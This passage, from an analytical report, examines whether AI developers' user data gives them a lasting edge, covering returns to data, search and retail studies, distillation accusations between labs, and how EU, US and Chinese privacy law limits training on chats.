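Anthropic also has plenty of money. Its revenue reached $17 billion in a quarter, against OpenAI's $10 billion. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its staff are another possible cause, since the company was founded by former OpenAI researchers who had learned from working on GPT-3 before Claude had any users.

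### Billions of people, but not for AI

People mostly use WhatsApp and Instagram to talk to one another, so Meta learns little from them about how to fix code or draft a contract. Its older assistant, Meta AI, is a better comparison. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it had a billion monthly users, as many as Gemini has now, yet Meta had just released Llama 4 to a poor reception. Meta AI is easy to reach through WhatsApp, where Zuckerberg says people use it most, so many of the requests it gets are probably short and casual.

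Meta had enough money and chips. It expects to spend $135–140 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. After Llama 4, it replaced the leaders of its AI work and hired many people from rivals, and by September 2026 it ranked third among developers. The audience for its apps had grown by only 3% in a year, so new staff and more computing power explain the recovery better than new users do.

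Zuckerberg expects Muse to become more valuable as more people and businesses join, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). This is a network effect, in which each user benefits from there being other users. For example, a customer's agent could book a table with a restaurant's agent. The network effect could make Muse very hard to compete with even if the underlying model never improved.

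### How close are the Chinese labs?

Chinese developers of open-weight models have often seemed just behind the leaders despite having few users in the West. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. On the new version, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, trailed by 12 points, and the best models with available weights trailed by 26. Souissi reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro downloadable soon afterwards (*Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, 2026).

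The gap varies greatly by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work done through typed commands, but scored 34% on a similar test of scientific research, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A lack of users could explain such gaps, but so could a lack of chips, since American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Developers may also have tuned their models to the older, more public tests.

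Comparing Chinese companies with one another removes some of these differences. DeepSeek's app had far more users than Moonshot's by QuestMobile's count, but Moonshot's model scored 46 and DeepSeek's 32. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek because its tested model was a small, cheap one. Open weights also weaken the link between use and learning, since Moonshot doesn't receive the conversations when a company runs Kimi on its own computers.

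### Why the next record is usually worth less

Economists would expect 30 times the users to bring less than 30 times the benefit. Suppose a lab wants to estimate how often people prefer a short answer. With n independent records, its typical error is proportional to 1/√n, which is Patel's power law with k = 0.5, so a developer with 25 times as many records as another has a fifth of the error. The reduction in error from one more record is proportional to 1/n^1.5, so the next record reduces the larger developer's error by only 1/125 as much as the smaller one's. Eventually the estimate is accurate enough that improving it wouldn't change any decision.

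Rare requests are an exception. Suppose the number of different kinds of request a developer sees grows with the square root of the number of conversations, much as the number of different words in a text grows with its length. The developer with 25 times the conversations would then see five times as many kinds of request. It would have the first few examples, which are the most useful, of each kind its rival has never seen.

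New tasks have a similar effect. When models first became able to work in a codebase for hours, every lab had almost no records of people supervising such work, and old chatbot conversations were a poor substitute. The first company to release a new ability can start collecting these records before its rivals, but its advantage lasts only until they have enough of their own.

### Measurements from shopping and search

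Amazon's sales forecasts provide a direct measurement of these returns. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues examined how forecasts improved with the number of products in a category, N, and the number of weeks of sales history for each product, T. In theory, the error should shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

With 10,000 products and 100 weeks, the sum is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. A hundred times as many products would lower it to 0.101, while four times as many weeks would lower it to 0.06. In the measured results, adding products to a category helped even less than this and mostly made no difference to the forecasts. A longer history improved them, with diminishing returns. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time in ways that neither the number of products nor the length of the history explained, and Bajari and colleagues attribute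 this to better models and technology.

An AI lab's users are roughly comparable to Amazon's products. Data from a million more people who each ask one question may improve a model less than a long record of how one difficult project turned out.

Web search is closer to a chatbot, and the evidence there is mixed. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the overall difference in quality came from less popular searches. In the American antitrust case against Google, rare searches also made up most of the company's advantage. An expert witness compared 3.7 million different search phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

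More data may still bring few extra customers. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third chose to keep it. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing, so better answers don't fully explain Google's size. The researchers also used Microsoft's search records to estimate that giving Bing all of Google's search and click data would have only a limited effect on market shares. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found that search engines lost little accuracy when they kept users' data for a shorter time.

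A search engine probably benefits more from each record than a general model does. If people searching for an obscure boiler part keep clicking the fourth result, the engine can move that result to the top without understanding boilers. A language model can sometimes answer a rare question by combining things it learned from common ones, so data on that exact question is less useful to it. But Klein's result suggests that a large audience could still matter for the hardest tasks, because they are rare in ordinary use. These studies measured clicks, market shares and sales forecasts rather than frontier capability, and no AI lab appears to have published a similar curve for its own users' data.

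### What competition authorities have concluded

An American court found that search has a feedback loop between usage and quality. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by using exclusive deals to deny rivals the scale they needed to improve. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors.

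Authorities have been more tentative about AI. In *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that the first developers could gain a lasting advantage from economies of scale and feedback effects, but treated this as a risk to watch. In a joint statement in July 2024, the American, British and EU authorities listed data, chips, computing power and expertise as inputs a few companies might control. Neither document estimates how much a developer's users improve its models. The rapid changes at the top of the index since then are hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop.

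### Rivals can copy the answers

Distillation could also keep a feedback loop from producing a lasting lead, as lvwerra argues. In February 2026, Anthropic described large-scale attempts to distil Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
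|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Moonshot's questions were about programming, tool use and reasoning by agents. In some of its questions, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so Claude was acting as a reward model for DeepSeek's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, in a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and getting round the restrictions meant to prevent it.

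This kind of copying is cheap. If each answer has 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers contain 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at Gemini 4 Neon's output price of $15 per million.

Both accusers have a stake in the matter because they compete with these companies, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Neither has shown how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. A large number of exchanges may not bring a large benefit, and DeepSeek's 150,000 are few by the standards of frontier training. The copier also has to choose its own questions, so it can learn how Claude answers a pharmacist only if it thinks to ask what a pharmacist would ask.

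Labs can make copying harder by hiding a model's detailed reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or limiting who gets access, but each measure has drawbacks. Strict account checks also turn away some honest users, and a model limited to a few approved customers gets little of the varied use that might have improved it.

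## How far does privacy law limit training on user data?

Privacy law probably keeps fewer conversations out of training than contracts with business customers and users' own settings do. It matters most for the conversations these don't exclude, especially for details about people who have never used the product.

### Contracts and settings

Much professional work is unavailable for training because labs' contracts generally exclude business customers' data. Anthropic's exclusion also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. For example, a lab can't train on a merger agreement that a lawyer drafts on her firm's account, but it may be able to if she asks about the same agreement from a personal account.

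| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT and Codex unless the user opts out | Excludes them unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on Claude and Claude Code if the user's setting allows it | Excludes them |
| Google | Trains on Gemini chats while the activity setting is on | Excludes Workspace and the paid API, but may use free API traffic |
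| Meta | Trains on chats with Meta AI; Europeans can object, but Americans have no general opt-out | Excludes Llama API traffic |
| xAI | Trains on Grok chats unless the user opts out | Excludes them |

The entries for Google, Meta and xAI reflect terms from 2025, which may have changed since.

Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025). It then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. Existing users had to choose a setting by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic told them that their data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, but it did not provide a measurement of that improvement.

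Anthropic keeps a user's data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. For someone who uses Claude steadily, the longer period lets Anthropic hold about 61 times as much text. Old conversations lose value as models change, so the data isn't 61 times as useful. Once a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

Opting out doesn't exclude all of a user's data from training. Anthropic's January 2026 policy makes exceptions for chats that users rate, as OpenAI's does, and for chats flagged for safety review, according to ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out*. OpenAI has a separate control for training on a programmer's full Codex environment, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it.

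### A brother's illness

Suppose an Italian woman asks a chatbot to help with a letter, using a personal account that allows training. She writes that her brother Marco, who teaches at the only secondary school in a small town, needs shorter hours because his multiple sclerosis has relapsed. Does privacy law allow the lab to train on the chat?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about a person who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Deleting Marco's name from the chat isn't enough, because the town probably has only one teacher with his illness. The chat is still personal data about both him and his sister.

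Purpose limitation also requires the lab to have a specific purpose for using the data. The sister supplied the details to get a letter, not to train a model. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, expects a company to explain what type of model it is developing, what the model should do, and whether the model is for internal use or for sale.

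The lab then needs a legal basis. Companies that don't ask for consent usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to pass a three-part test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If the lab could achieve its purpose just as effectively without personal data, or with less of it, the use fails this part.
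3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the lab's interest.

The more easily paid experts and synthetic data can replace users, the harder it is for a lab to argue under the second part that it needs the sister's letter. A lab therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to claim that user data is valuable, and readers should treat such claims with some caution.

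The third part depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The sister may have seen a notice about training, though the EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that users expected it. Marco has no relationship with the lab and may not know that the chat exists. He has a right to object to the use of his data, and the lab must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. But he can't use that right if he doesn't know about the chat. The EDPB suggests that labs wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to use their rights, which would help his sister more than him.

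His diagnosis is a bigger problem because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other "special categories" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person's own decision to make the information public. A legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, and his sister can't consent on his behalf. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. On a strict reading, the lab must remove the diagnosis or leave the chat out of the training data.

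### When a model counts as personal data

Suppose the lab trains on the chat anyway. According to the EDPB, the model is not necessarily anonymous just because it contains weights rather than a file about Marco. It is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from the weights is insignificant, and so is the chance that an answer would reveal such data. A model that could tell a stranger which teacher in the town had multiple sclerosis would fail this test.

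The EDPB says regulators might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because outsiders have fewer ways to attack the internal model. The same training data could therefore cause less legal trouble in a model that the lab never releases.

If the model contains personal data, training it unlawfully may also make it unlawful to operate, depending on the circumstances. If the lab can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the training broke the law. The lab could still be fined for the training.

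### What regulators have achieved

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first by temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company hadn't established a proper legal basis for training.

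The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge on 18 March 2026 and annulled the fine without deciding whether the training was lawful. The regulator in the EU country where a company is based normally leads its cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case, as Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains. The court examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

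*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal critique of the ruling, points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had an Irish base. Ireland may therefore have no power over the company's conduct at the launch, in which case nobody does. The Garante could still appeal when the court announced its decision, but none of the accounts cited here reports an appeal.

Ireland got X to stop training on Europeans' public posts without fining it. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from using the posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether the training had been lawful. It can fine X up to 4% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025), but no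 decision appears in the sources cited here. A second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images that Grok made, not its training (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened in June 2024. It resumed in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's answers. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction on 23 May 2025. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object or make their posts private.

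The court was also more lenient about health data than the strict reading allows. It held that when a user's post mentions someone else's illness, the ban applies only after that person asks Meta to remove the information. On that view, Marco would have to request removal before the ban applied. But this was an interim ruling about public posts, and a court might well require more protection for a private chat.

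### A proposal to make AI training easier

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data where necessary to develop and operate AI.

The member states kept the article in a draft in February 2026, reduced it to an explanatory recital in May, and restored it in September as Article 88 bis, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it does, the two must negotiate a final text with the Commission. As of December 2026, the article is still a proposal, and the existing test applies.

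The campaign group noyb thinks the article would make nearly all processing for AI lawful without consent, including the use of old chats and posts. European Law Blog argues more narrowly that the three-part test would still formally apply, but that lawmakers would have settled in advance part of what a company now has to prove in each case. The second reading is closer to the text, though companies could still find the test much easier to pass.

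Using Marco's diagnosis would need a separate exception. The package includes one for sensitive data used to develop AI, and the Council wants to add safeguards to it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Council also wants to clarify when coded data are personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records may be personal data for the company that collected them but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. If a lab gave coded chats to such a recipient, the lab would still have to follow the GDPR.

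The EU has already passed a different law with a similar name, the AI Omnibus. It lets developers use sensitive data more widely to detect and correct bias (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). The law doesn't give labs general permission to train on medical chats.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's law gives people the right to see and delete their data and to stop a company from selling it, but a lab that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't selling them. Several other states require consent for the use of sensitive data. Under Washington's health-data law, which is stricter than most, a company needs consent from the person the data describes, unless it needs the data to provide something that person, and not a relative, requested.

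The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, warned in February 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to train AI on data it already had. Besides demanding money, the FTC can make companies delete models, as it did in 2021 when the photo app Everalbum had built facial-recognition models from users' pictures without proper consent. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it reduced its legal risk by asking users for their choice in a pop-up window and applying the new terms only to new or resumed chats.

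Since January 2026, California has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. OpenAI's summary mentions information from users but doesn't give amounts.

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary too. Under the official template, a provider must state whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it used data from its other products. It must also place the total amount of text in one of three broad bands; the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A provider could therefore answer "yes" whether user data supplied a few thousand corrected answers or a large part of post-training.

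In China, rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI providers to protect users' inputs and forbid them from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify someone. To train on personal information, providers need consent or another legal ground. An official security standard also requires them to give users an easy way to refuse training on their inputs, no more than four clicks from the main screen. Chinese labs can still train on the chats of users who do not opt out, much as American labs can.

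### Removing people from the data

Labs can try to comply with privacy law by filtering personal details out of chats. But even at the 98% catch rate of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, all ten details in a chat that contains ten would be removed only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), if each miss is independent. Even if the filter caught every detail it was built to find, such as names and addresses, it could leave in a reference to the town's only secondary school, which could help identify the person, and a mention of their relapse.

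The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones. This works well for language models because the real names seldom matter. Removing Marco's diagnosis, however, would make the chat safer but less useful, because a model learning to write to employers about illness needs examples that name the illness.

Differential privacy, which Google's Urania applies to usage statistics, can also limit what a model learns from any one conversation. At each training step, the lab caps the influence of every conversation and adds random noise:

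update = (sum of capped contributions + noise) / number of conversations

Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 1. If 500 of 10,000 conversations push the model in the same direction at the cap, their combined effect is 500 times the noise, and the model learns from them. If only Marco's sister's chat pushes in some direction, its effect is no larger than the noise. That protects Marco, but it would equally hide a specialist's correction of a mistake nobody else had noticed.

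Training with differential privacy also makes a model much less capable. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely this way and found it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A lab could use differential privacy only in the stage that trains on chats, which should reduce capability much less.

If Marco complains after training, the lab may need to remove the influence of his chat from the model, which researchers call unlearning. The only certain way is to retrain the model without the chat, and no lab would repeat a frontier training run for each complaint. It could divide the data among several smaller models and retrain only the one trained on his chat, but together they would probably perform worse than one model trained on all the data.

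Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, but the information may only be hidden. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2024 and found that the models retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Labs therefore have good reason to remove personal details before training. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic promises only to leave it out of future training.

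### Has the law slowed a frontier model?

Privacy law has delayed products in Europe. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the Irish regulator asked for more information. Meta held back its assistant in 2024 when it paused training on European posts, then released it in Europe in March 2025.

It is hard to find a frontier model that privacy law slowed. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, a month after it paused plans to train on Europeans' posts. xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 after X had promised to stop using Europeans' posts. Either company might have built a better model with the missing data, but neither has published a comparison. Public posts are also a poor guide to the value of users' private chats with a model, because posts don't show how anyone reacted to the model's answers.

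By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had built some of the strongest coding models available, although it still didn't train on consumer chats and its contracts excluded business customers' work from training. So a lab could reach the frontier of coding without routinely training on its customers' conversations. But Anthropic could still learn from users' ratings, fault reports and usage statistics. It had also chosen this limit itself and later dropped it, presumably because it expected the value of the conversations to outweigh the criticism.

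Losing European users' conversations might matter little to a model's average performance. Suppose they make up 15% of a lab's usable conversations, and errors fall with the number of conversations according to the power law that Patel proposed for working copies of a model. Losing them would then raise the model's errors by roughly 8% if the exponent k is 0.5 and by less than 2% if k is 0.1. But the loss would be uneven. A lab that couldn't train on any Italian user's chats would lose nearly all its examples of Italians correcting its Italian, and would have to pay people in Italy to supply them.
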